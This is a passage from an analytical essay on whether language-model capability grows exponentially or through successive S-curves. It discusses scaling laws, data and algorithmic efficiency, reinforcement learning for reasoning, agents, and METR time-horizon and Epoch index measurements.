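But the ceiling applied to the methods and prices that Hubbert knew. Horizontal drilling combined with hydraulic fracturing, which cracks rock with high-pressure fluid, opened up oil trapped in shale. Annual production passed the 1970 peak in 2018 and reached about 13 million barrels a day in 2024. A new S-curve had replaced the old one, but it did not restore growth to anywhere near the old exponential pace. Output in 2024 was only about 1.4 times the 1970 level, an average gain of 0.6% a year.

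### Tests on dozens of technologies

Larger samples are stronger evidence than three cases, which can be chosen to suit an argument. In 2005 Sood and Tellis examined 14 technologies from four markets, including lighting and computer displays. They found that performance typically stayed flat for years and then jumped, rather than following the single smooth S-curve described in management textbooks. Gas-discharge lamps, for example, lost their lead to arc-discharge lamps, stagnated for almost 20 years, and then improved enough to regain it. The rule that a company should abandon a technology once its curve flattens would have been wrong in this case. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) builds this pattern into a forecasting model called Step And Wait.

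Costs across whole industries look much smoother. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues collected cost and production data for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. For each past date, they fitted several formulas to the earlier data only and compared the forecasts with what happened. The formulas included a generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially with time, and Wright's law, in which cost falls as a power of cumulative production. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. Most technologies improved roughly exponentially, and computers differed mainly in how fast they improved.

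The error grew with the forecast period, and the square root of the logarithmic error typically rose by 0.025 a year. In the paper's own forecast for electricity from home solar panels, based on data up to 2009, the expected error was a factor of 2 for 2020 and about 5 for 2030.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, modelled this growth in uncertainty with data on 53 technologies. In their model, the logarithm of cost changes each year by a fixed trend plus a random shock:

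yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here μ is the trend and nₜ the shock. A bad year does not cancel out later, since the next year starts from the new level. Suppose a forecaster estimates μ from m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead. If the shocks are independent with variance s², the variance of the forecast error is

s² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from not knowing the trend exactly. The second is larger when τ exceeds m, meaning the forecast covers more years than the data. METR's time-horizon series starts in 2019, so by this measure an extrapolation to 2030 is reasonable, but most of the error in one to 2040 would come from uncertainty about the slope. In practice, shocks also tend to carry over from one year to the next, which makes the errors larger.

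Farmer and Lafond found that trends sometimes break, but that the breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. Some technologies, however, have no trend of falling costs to extend. Their examples include coal, whose price after inflation has fluctuated for 150 years without falling, and US nuclear power, which became two or three times as expensive. The price of solar modules fell by a factor of about 2,330 over a shorter period than the 150 years for coal.

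The reason costs fall so steadily matters as much as how well a curve fits them. If cost falls exponentially at the rate a while cumulative production grows exponentially at the rate g, then cost is proportional to (cumulative production)^(−a/g), which is Wright's law. Nagy and colleagues found that production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, so their data could barely distinguish progress due to time from progress due to making more. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), again gave Wright's law only a slight advantage. If demand stopped growing, costs would keep falling at the same rate under Moore's law, but progress would slow under Wright's law, as it did for airspeed once few people wanted to fly faster.

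### How long are the flat stretches?

Modis proposes that periods of slow growth last about as long as the periods of fast growth before them. From this he predicted a decade of slow growth for the internet, with the share of people online outside the United States and the European Union levelling off at 33%. Instead, the number of users kept rising, and by 2023 about two-thirds of the world's population was online. Slow periods in other technologies show no sign of a common length either. Gas-discharge lamps went almost 20 years without an improvement, and US oil production took 48 years to pass its old record.

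Artificial intelligence went through two "AI winters", roughly 1974–80 and 1987–2000, when funding and confidence collapsed after earlier promises had failed. Sceptics cite them as evidence that AI's S-curves do not arrive on time. The usual reply is that computer chess performance kept improving through both. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, during the second winter.

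The reply shows that capability can keep improving through a funding winter, but chess was a favourable case. Chess programs improved largely by searching more positions, and hardware kept getting faster because businesses and households were buying computers for other purposes. Other branches of AI did not have this advantage. Language models have less of it today, since most of the growth in their training compute has come from AI developers spending more. If investors lost confidence, progress in both hardware and research would therefore slow.

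### Which technologies get counted?

People remember the technologies that kept growing, so examples of sustained growth may be a biased sample. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* criticizes Kurzweil's 2005 book for charting the growth of memory chips, processors and internet hosts while omitting the many technologies that broke his law. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier had earlier asked whether Kurzweil was choosing points to fit his curves. Kurzweil answered that the trends become clearer as he adds more machines, and that the extra points reveal the cascade of S-curves. His answer addresses the concern that he chose convenient computers, but not the concern that he chose computing over technologies that stopped growing.

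The larger samples reduce the problem but don't remove it. Nagy and colleagues included every technology for which they could find suitable data, whatever its trend. But they required at least ten consecutive years of both cost and production figures, which are seldom available for products that fail early. Their sample also contains few technologies in decline, since annual production rarely fell much. The forecast errors they report are therefore probably smaller than they would be for a technology chosen at random.

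Forecasters also chose language models because the models have improved so quickly, and part of any exceptional run may be luck that will not repeat. The fairest comparison would be with all the technologies that looked equally impressive after seven years, including those that stalled in the eighth, but nobody has assembled that sample.

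## Which successive improvements have driven language models, and which have flattened?

Developers have improved language models by adding one method on top of another: larger training runs, better data, training on instructions, reinforcement learning for reasoning, longer thinking during use, and agents with tools. The older methods still produce gains, but each further gain takes more resources. Much of the progress since late 2024 has come from reinforcement learning and what it made possible.

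### Larger pre-training runs

In pre-training, the first stage of training, a model processes a vast amount of text and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. Researchers call its average prediction error the loss. For years developers lowered the loss mainly by using more compute. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Toby Ord estimates that each model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much compute as the one before it.

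In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss falls smoothly as a power of compute, a pattern known as a scaling law. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form:

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

C is training compute, A is a constant, and L∞ is a floor that no amount of compute can lower. The exponent α sets how fast the loss above that floor shrinks as compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues used a floor of 1.9 and measured an exponent of 0.093 for small Transformers. Suppose a model starts with a loss of 2.90, one unit above that floor. Each tenfold increase in compute then multiplies the loss above the floor by 10^(−0.093), or 0.81.

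| Compute | Excess loss | Total loss | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.90 | |
| 10 | 0.81 | 2.71 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.65 | 2.55 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.53 | 2.43 | 0.13 |
| 10,000 | 0.42 | 2.32 | 0.10 |

Halving the excess takes about 1,700 times the compute, or about five years if compute grows 4.2-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates. These figures depend heavily on the exponent. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found an exponent of 0.154, using different data and a different way of dividing text into tokens. At that value, halving the excess takes only 90 times the compute, or about three years.

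A power law has no inflection point, so the formula gives no point at which pre-training flattens, but the next tenfold increase in scale can stop being worth its price. In May 2025 Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) asked whether the returns to pre-training were mostly gone, and five months later Ord wrote that its scaling had stalled. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, it was concentrating on the later stages of training, applied to a smaller model. This is good evidence that OpenAI had found a better use for its money, but weaker evidence that pre-training had stalled, since a company can leave a method that still works for one that gives more per dollar. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute again.

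### Linear progress from exponential inputs

Some commentators conclude from these diminishing returns that AI progress was never exponential. In their view, capability rises with the logarithm of resources while resources grow exponentially, so capability rises in a straight line:

score = a + b × ln C, and C = C0 × e^(gt), so score = a + b × ln C0 + b × g × t

The slope is b × g, where g is the growth rate of compute. If g halves, the yearly gain halves too, but the score keeps rising as long as compute grows. If compute grew only as fast as individual chips improve, 1.41-fold a year instead of 4.2-fold, progress would run at 24% of its former speed. An improvement that used to take two and a half years would then take more than ten, which many users would call a plateau.

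This view fits the Epoch Capabilities Index, whose points are linear by design, better than it fits METR's time horizon. But the two are compatible. If the logarithm of the horizon rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, the horizon grows exponentially as long as compute does. With the same fall in compute growth, a horizon that had doubled every four months would double every 17 months.

All this assumes that compute explains the gains, but GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.5 with less training compute. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI newsletter from February 2026, Anson Ho observes that capabilities had risen over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data is the more likely explanation. A defender of the linear view could reply that the relevant resources also include the compute models use while answering, which grew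 enormously.

### Better algorithms and better data

Kaplan's group recommended that developers enlarge their models faster than their datasets as compute budgets grew. Hoffmann's group found that the two should grow in equal proportion, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained to demonstrate it. Adopting the rule required no new technology. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 2023 compute budgets, it helped as much as having 3.7 times the compute, if developers had been following Kaplan's rule until then.

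On a logarithmic scale, Chinchilla scaling and the switch from LSTMs to Transformers together make up 88% of the efficiency gains up to 2023 that could be traced to specific innovations. All the other innovations counted improved efficiency by a combined factor of only 2.6. Most individual refinements cut compute by less than half.

Chinchilla scaling, like the Transformer, brings larger gains at larger budgets. For the Transformer, the reason is its steeper scaling law. If an old method has exponent α and a new one a larger exponent α′, the old method needs more compute to match the new one by a factor proportional to

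C^(α′/α − 1)

where C is the compute of the new model. With equal exponents the advantage is constant. With an exponent 25% larger, the advantage grows tenfold whenever compute grows 10,000-fold. When Gundlach and colleagues removed the main refinements made since 2017 from a modern Transformer, its exponent hardly changed, so those refinements give much the same advantage at any size.

By one estimate, a decade of better algorithms may have brought only a 20-fold gain at training budgets of 10^16 operations, which are tiny by current standards. Hardware improving at the pace of Moore's law would have brought a 32-fold gain over the same period. A researcher testing ideas on small models could therefore easily discard one as important as the Transformer. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version of this dependence on scale, in which better algorithms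 bring no gain until a developer has enough compute to exploit them.

Other researchers attribute most of the progress to data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge compares Llama 2, trained mostly on ordinary web pages, with the later Qwen3, trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. He suspects that Llama 2 knows more about obscure forum posts from 2008, which nobody tests.

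Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took a published model design and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on combinations of them, and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At their largest budget, 10^19 operations, better data had cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and better model designs by 3.7. Those factors multiply to about 44, but the improvement they measured when changing both at once was 1.57-fold a year, or only about 15-fold over the six years.

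Gundlach and colleagues allow at most a factor of 3 for data, partly because they measure how well a model predicts text. Patel and Han measure how well it answers test questions, where carefully filtered text should help most. Patel and Han also warn that filtering may help large models less. They did not test synthetic data, and most of the datasets they compared are selections from the same archive of web pages. There is a limit to how much developers can improve such a selection.

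These disagreements show up in estimates of how fast efficiency improves:

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Public datasets and designs, 2019–2025, very small models | 1.57× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Selected innovations, 2012–2023, extrapolated to large models | 2.1× |
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× |
| Epoch AI | All training, best guess in February 2026 | 10× (80% interval 2× to 50×) |
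| MIRI | Cheapest model to match an existing level of capability | 60× |

The third row comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, 2024), which also found that compute growth had mattered more than algorithms over the previous decade. The last row comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* and depends on subjective weights. It measures how quickly followers reduce the compute needed to match existing models, not how quickly the best models improve. Followers can use distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of its training compute, but the larger model had to be trained first.

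These estimates are too far apart to show whether efficiency gains have begun to slow. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that at least one kind of gain, from tuning software for a particular chip and model size, always has a limit. Each new chip or model size gives engineers something new to tune, so these gains form a small series of S-curves.

### Instruction tuning

After pre-training, a model continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may produce more questions, as if completing an exam paper. To correct this, developers train it further on examples of instructions with good answers. They then have people rank its answers, train a second model to predict the rankings, and use reinforcement learning to train the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly.

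The gain was large and took little compute. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. ChatGPT followed later that year. Sources disagree about whether this counts as an efficiency gain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists it among changes that cannot sensibly be expressed as compute savings, while others point out that a small tuned model can do what previously required a much larger untuned one.

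Instruction tuning was probably the closest to a one-time gain. Once a model reliably follows instructions, more of this tuning mostly changes the manner of its answers, and the harder problems are limits on what it can do.

### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024. Reasoning models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. In training, they attempt many problems whose answers a computer can check, so no person has to rank their responses. Training reinforces the steps that led to correct answers.

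The preview version of o1 scored at the 62nd percentile of human competitors on programming-contest problems, compared with the 11th for GPT-4o, according to *Reasoning models beginning with OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 transformed the industry*. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025), Ho and Arden Berg fitted a curve relating the pre-training compute of OpenAI's ordinary models to their test scores, and used it to estimate how much compute an ordinary model would have needed to match its reasoning counterpart. On difficult science and mathematics questions, it would have needed around ten times as much, while the reasoning model actually used less than 20% more training compute. The estimate is rough, with individual values ranging from 1 to 100 times.

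The benefit was uneven, with no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks examined and little on creative writing or guessing where a photograph was taken. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) links reasoning models to faster progress on three of four measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. The exception was WeirdML, where models get five attempts to submit working code without outside tools. Recent training has not targeted these conditions.

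Reasoning models improved so fast partly because their reinforcement learning started out so cheap. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* cites an estimate of $1 million for this stage of DeepSeek's R1, when leading pre-training runs often cost tens of millions. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning typically took 10^23 to 10^24 operations, at most a hundredth of the total for the largest models, and was growing tenfold every three to five months. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* (May 2025) calculated that at such a pace it would catch up with total training compute within perhaps a year, and could then grow only as fast as the total, about fourfold a year. If returns are logarithmic, slowing from thousandfold to fourfold growth a year would cut the yearly gain from reinforcement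 learning by about 80%.

### S-curves in reinforcement learning

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted S-curves to this kind of training:

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R is the share of test problems the model solves after C units of reinforcement-learning compute, and R0 is the share at the start. A is the ceiling, Cmid is the compute at which the model has achieved half the available gain, and B is the steepness. R is exactly a logistic curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute. With B = 2, about the value for their best recipe, going from 20% to 80% of the available gain takes only four times the compute.

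Most of the study's experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters and about 53,000 mathematics problems, with 1,000 of them held back for testing. The study took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). For the longest run, the study fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and used it to predict the next 50,000, and the results followed the prediction closely. Three repeats of the same recipe gave ceilings within about 0.02 of one another.

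Several changes raised the ceiling. The largest reported effect, a rise from 0.52 to 0.61, came from using 32-bit numbers in the model's last layer. This reduced a mismatch between the software that generated answers and the software that learned from them, which assigned slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. Newer formulas for turning rewards into updates also raised the ceiling, as did larger batches of problems, answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000, and a larger starting model. The larger model overtook the small one's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

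Other changes mainly affected the speed of training. When the chips generating answers ran continuously instead of pausing for each update, training reached almost the same ceiling much sooner. Larger batches and longer answers raised the ceiling but gave worse results early on, so anyone judging by a short trial would have rejected them.

However, the fixes overlap. When Khatri and colleagues undid one choice at a time in their finished recipe, most versions ended up near the same ceiling. For the 8-billion-parameter model, even the number format made little difference.

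The ceiling of 0.61 applies to one model, trained with one recipe on one set of problems that was repeated many times. Any pass rate must flatten before it reaches 1, but these runs were levelling off well below that. Developers who changed the recipe moved to a new curve with a higher ceiling, much as engine designers did with airspeed.

Later work casts doubt on how well anyone can measure the ceiling. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that the available runs were too short to determine it. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-curve with a law in which the score rises with the logarithm of compute, and finds that both fit almost perfectly. The plateau usually appears only well beyond the length of most training runs. Both laws predicted mathematics scores reliably up to twice the compute used for fitting, but were less reliable on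 coding and planning. There is good evidence that individual runs follow S-curves, but very little about where the ceiling lies for the largest models. Even so, planning such runs is becoming more systematic. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that the best model size and training settings follow power laws in compute.

### What further scaling would cost

Ord analyzed published charts of OpenAI's models. On AIME, an American mathematics competition, o1's score rose from about 33% to 66% when reinforcement-learning compute grew 100-fold. At that slope, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times the compute. A later chart covering o1 and o3 shows a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase. Letting the model think longer raises the score from 20% to 80% with only 100 times the inference compute.

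He then estimates how much more reinforcement learning compute would match one GPT-sized step, a 100-fold increase in pre-training compute. Earlier studies suggest that such a step matches about a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute. Since reinforcement learning needs twice as many powers of ten as inference does, its compute would have to grow 1,000,000-fold.

Developers could scale up this stage by such factors while it was a tiny part of training. Raising it from 1% to 10% of the pre-training compute increases total training compute by only 9%. Once the two stages use equal compute, another tenfold increase in this stage makes the total 5.5 times as large. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached equal compute in July 2025. Ord concluded in October that one more tenfold increase might bring another jump in reasoning, but that scaling with little added compute would end there.

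The million-fold figure is a product of several rough estimates, and all the slopes come from one company's recipes. Khatri and colleagues' fourfold figure for a 20-to-80 rise covers only the gain available to a single run, whereas Ord's 10,000-fold figure compares model generations across nearly the whole range of a test, so the two are not directly comparable. Developers also don't have to scale up an inefficient method a million-fold if they can find a better one, and Khatri and colleagues show that recipes differ in how fast they improve a model and how far.

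Progress continued after Ord wrote. Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, an ECI of 166, against 150 for GPT-5. Models could therefore still improve a great deal after the cheapest phase of reinforcement learning was supposed to be nearly over. Ord's arithmetic could still be right, since OpenAI may have gained those 16 points through better data or longer thinking.

### Longer thinking

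Ord regards inference as the main remaining way to turn more compute into better results. A model can use the extra compute to write a longer chain of reasoning, or to make several attempts and choose among them. The returns are again logarithmic, and on some tests the score levels off below 80% however long the reasoning runs.

Estimates of how much of the reasoning models' advantage comes from thinking longer depend on the method. Ord attributes most of the first jump in performance to longer thinking. Ho and Berg, comparing versions of Claude, attribute about half of the gain to the training and half to longer thinking, which used 10 to 20 times as many tokens. The two effects may be impossible to separate cleanly, because the training makes long chains of reasoning useful.

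A developer pays for a training run once and spreads the expense over every user, but during inference a chain of thought 30 times as long costs 30 times as much on every question. Longer chains of thought can therefore keep raising performance on valuable problems long after they have become too expensive for ordinary ones. A test with a fixed budget per question would then show a plateau that a test with a generous budget would not.

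### Agents with tools

An agent is a model running in a loop. It issues a command, such as a web search or a program to run, receives the result, and decides what to do next. Adding tools to a finished model gives a modest gain on exam-style questions. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 17.7% with tools on a hard test covering 100 subjects, just over 3 points more than without them, according to *Reasoning models beginning with OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 transformed the industry*. Tools matter much more for editing files and running tests, work that a model can hardly begin without them.

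The larger change came when developers applied reinforcement learning directly to such work. They build simulated workplaces, called environments, with tasks and automatic checks, and reward the agent for finishing the tasks. The method is the same one behind o1, but the agent trains on jobs that take many steps instead of exam questions.

Real use gives some evidence that this layer is still rising. Epoch AI found that the share of working days on which contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, completed very-high-effort code rose from about 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8% a year later. However, this is only one project, at a company with strong reasons to use its own product. Gains also remain uneven across fields. GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch AI's mathematics index in September 2026 but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering.

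Whether agents count as a new layer comparable to reasoning depends partly on how a layer is defined. They changed what people use models for at least as much as o1 did. But the training technique extends o1's, and there seems to be no published estimate of its contribution like Ho and Berg's factor of ten. In September 2026, Patel and Han still credited reinforcement learning with many of the gains of the previous two years. A possible successor is training groups of agents to divide up work, which Epoch AI predicted in August 2025. Its separate contribution is also unmeasured.

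If agents are a continuation of reasoning, that one technique has carried much of the growth for more than two years, and its position on its own S-curve matters a great deal. Ge and colleagues tried to locate it with the two-part formula they fitted to METR's data, using models released up to November 2025. They dated the inflection point of base models to 21 November 2024 and that of reasoning to 6 June 2026. After June 2026, both components would be past half their ceilings, so neither could double. Under their formula, the time horizon would stay below four times its June 2026 level unless there was another breakthrough.

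## Do the measurements show exponential progress?

METR's time horizon has grown exponentially since 2019, and faster since 2024, with no sign of a plateau by November 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen in a nearly straight line over the past two years, but this is probably much the same trend on a different scale. Data from inside AI companies are less impressive, especially for work that has to succeed more than half the time. It is too early to test the ceiling that Ge and colleagues' formula implies, because a fourfold rise from June 2026 would take about eight months at the recent pace.

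### METR's record since 2019

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives rounded figures for all the models below except GPT-2, whose figure comes from METR's first set of tasks. The last column shows the constant doubling time that would produce each model's figure from the one above it.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
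| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 7.1 months |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.0 months |

Over the whole seven years the horizon grew about 21,600-fold, doubling every 5.8 months on average. METR's early estimate was a doubling every seven months. After METR revised its tasks in January 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimated from the new data that the horizon was growing tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months, compared with about threefold a year before 2024. The post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending.

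The last row is the least certain. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR had little evidence for an upper limit on its ability, and the confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. The doubling time since GPT-5 could therefore be anything from six weeks to eight months, which is why Lee thinks the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be a statistical artefact. This uncertainty affects the long-run average much less. The doubling time since GPT-2 would be 6.4 months at the low end of the interval and 5.0 months at the high end.

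Horizons also change when METR changes its method. METR reports that version 1.1 raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and GPT-5's horizon rose from a little over two hours to about three. In March METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of older models by less. At four months per doubling, 20% equals about six weeks of progress. That hardly affects the trend, but it could reverse a close ranking of two models if their figures came from different versions.

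### Could errors in the human times create the trend?

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin questions the human times because METR found its testers mainly through its staff's professional contacts, had only about three successful attempts per task, and paid people by the hour, which could reward slowness despite the bonuses for speed. For 29% of the tasks in version 1.1, METR had no valid human time and used an expert's estimate instead. Witkin also checked 35 of the task families in METR's main collection and found that 11 consisted of tasks with public solutions, which models may have memorised.

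ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the calculation. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual testers would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts would raise them by 28 to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the line up or down on a logarithmic scale without changing its slope.

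Only an error that changes with task length or release date can affect the slope. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have had stronger testers on the harder tasks, though checking this would require data from METR. Their speed would make long tasks look shorter than they are, so the true growth would be faster than METR's estimate. If newer models have memorised more solutions, the true growth could instead be slower than the estimate.

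Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different distortion. METR's method assumes that every doubling of the human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They dropped this assumption and estimated the difficulty of the 228 tasks from the results of 26 models. They found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. A small improvement can therefore raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger one. Their estimates did better than METR's on all 12 of their tests on held-out data, mainly because of better results for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

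Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, the ability scores were almost identical to METR's published curve. METR's chart may therefore track ability on these tasks more accurately than it tracks human time. They do not dispute the exponential growth. Estimating the horizons does not involve release dates, so the method does not force the points onto a line.

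### The November update

METR's new tasks extend the upper end of the range, where the old tasks no longer gave useful measurements. The reported doubling time on the new tasks is about 3.6 months, close to that on version 1.1.

The update reports weaker results on tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results cover only one date in late 2026, so they don't show how fast models are improving at such work.

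Most of METR's tasks, like those used to train reasoning models, have answers that a computer can check, so the exponential mostly describes progress on such tasks. But it may take months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice. If models improve slowly at choosing research directions, the time horizon could keep doubling while the amount of research they can do without people levels off.

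### A straight line and an exponential

According to Epoch AI, the ECI has gained about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI keeps a similar index that includes its own internal tests. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that this index has gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. The two indexes combine different benchmarks, so the faster gain on OpenAI's index does not show that OpenAI is ahead of the field.

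A steady number of points each year looks undramatic beside a quantity that doubles every four months. But suppose the horizon H depends on the index in this way:

log₂ H = a + b × ECI

Here a and b are constants. Each increase of 1/b points doubles the horizon, so linear growth in the ECI corresponds to exponential growth in hours. With 14 points and three doublings a year, one doubling corresponds to about 4.7 points. Earthquake magnitude works similarly. An increase of one unit means about 32 times as much energy, so charts of magnitude and energy can look very different for the same earthquakes.

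Progress on WeirdML looks linear on one scale and exponential on another. When Epoch AI built an ability index from the second version of WeirdML, a single straight line fitted it best. *WeirdML Time Horizons* instead expressed models' WeirdML results as human working time, and found that the horizon doubled every 4.8 months (95% confidence interval 3.8 to 5.8), from 24 minutes for GPT-4 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5's horizon was 14.5 hours, nearly five times its horizon on METR's tasks. The doubling times on WeirdML and METR's tasks are similar, but the length of the horizon in hours depends heavily on which tasks the test contains.

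Some measures show differently shaped progress. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, the perplexity of OpenAI's models, which reflects only pre-training, barely changed, while METR's time horizon rose about 90-fold, from 4 minutes to about 6 hours. No sensible change of scale would make these two trends match. According to Zvi, perplexity improved sharply from GPT-5.3 onwards. Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's perplexity curve is partly a measurement artefact, but Zvi doubts this.

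### Has progress sped up?

Epoch AI tested this in April 2026 on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and its WeirdML index. On these scales a straight line means a steady pace, which for METR's horizon is a constant doubling time. Epoch compared the straight line with seven alternatives, including a parabola, an exponential, a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date, and separate lines for models with and without reasoning.

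A flexible curve will always fit past data well, so Epoch judged the curves by how well they predicted later data. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured its error over the following months, added one observation, and repeated this. The main criterion was the error over the next six months. Epoch also prepared the data in four ways. In one, it drew straight lines between successive record-setting models to estimate a value for every day, because more frequent releases can otherwise look like faster progress.

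On every measure except WeirdML, the two separate lines did best. Reasoning models brought a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as models without reasoning. Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a change.

Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the two lines, but the fits imply very different futures. Under the two-line fit, the pace changed once, and the horizon now grows exponentially with a shorter doubling time. Under the exponential fit to the logarithm of the horizon, the doubling time keeps shrinking. The data Epoch had in April could not distinguish between these possibilities. The ECI's steady rise of 14 points a year since late 2024 fits a single change of pace better.

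### What can the vertical axis tell us?

Whether capability is growing exponentially depends on what one unit of capability is. We can say that progress is accelerating only if the steps on the axis are equal, so that a gain of one unit always means the same amount of improvement. To say that one model is ten times as capable as another, we also need an axis with a true zero. Physicists can compare the energies of earthquakes in this way because they define energy independently of the magnitude scale, but nobody has defined AI capability independently of the scales used to measure it.

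Each existing measure bases its units on something other than capability itself. On a percentage score, the improvement represented by going from 60% to 70% depends on which questions the test includes. The ECI's units depend on the logistic formula, and other S-shaped formulas could fit the benchmark results about as well while spacing the models differently. METR's units are based on human working time, which reflects how slow tasks are for people. The flat region between 2 and 30 minutes shows that this can differ from how hard they are for models.

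People also design benchmarks to distinguish between existing models. If they start writing tests that cover a wider or narrower range of difficulty, the measured pace of progress can change even if models keep improving at the same rate. These design habits affect both the ECI and METR's tasks, so the fact that both show progress speeding up in 2024 is weaker evidence than it would be if the two measures were independent.

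Treating hours as units of capability gives absurd results. METR estimated a time horizon of under 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, three months later. Measured in hours, that gain was bigger than all previous AI progress combined. On a logarithmic scale it was a little over one doubling, which sounds far more reasonable, but the choice of that scale is based on judgement about the models, not on the data.

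Many useful claims don't need a scale with equal steps. If one model scores higher than another across many tests, it is very likely better at what those tests measure, whatever the scale. Changing the scale also doesn't change the order in which models passed a given level, or the dates. We can also forecast the measure itself, such as the year when a model will complete half of METR's month-long tasks. Anyone can check such a forecast, and it is useful to the extent that the tasks resemble work people want done.

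Saying that a model is "ten times more capable", that one release was a bigger leap than another, or that "AI capability is growing exponentially" is justified only if the speaker names a measure and means only that measure. METR's horizon is growing exponentially, but it is measured by how long the tasks in METR's collection take people.

### How small gains in reliability lengthen tasks

A long task gives a model many chances to fail. Suppose every step succeeds with probability p, the steps are independent, and one mistake ruins the result. The chance of completing n steps is pⁿ, so the model has even odds when pⁿ = 1/2. This gives

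n = ln(1/2) / ln p ≈ 0.69 / (1 − p)

At 99% accuracy per step, n is about 69, and at 99.5% it is about 138. The extra half a percentage point doubles the length of the task because it halves the error rate. The error rate halves from each row of this table to the next.

| Accuracy per step | Gain over the previous row | Steps at even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | | 7 |
| 95% | 5 points | 14 |
| 97.5% | 2.5 points | 27 |
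| 98.75% | 1.25 points | 55 |
| 99.375% | 0.625 points | 111 |

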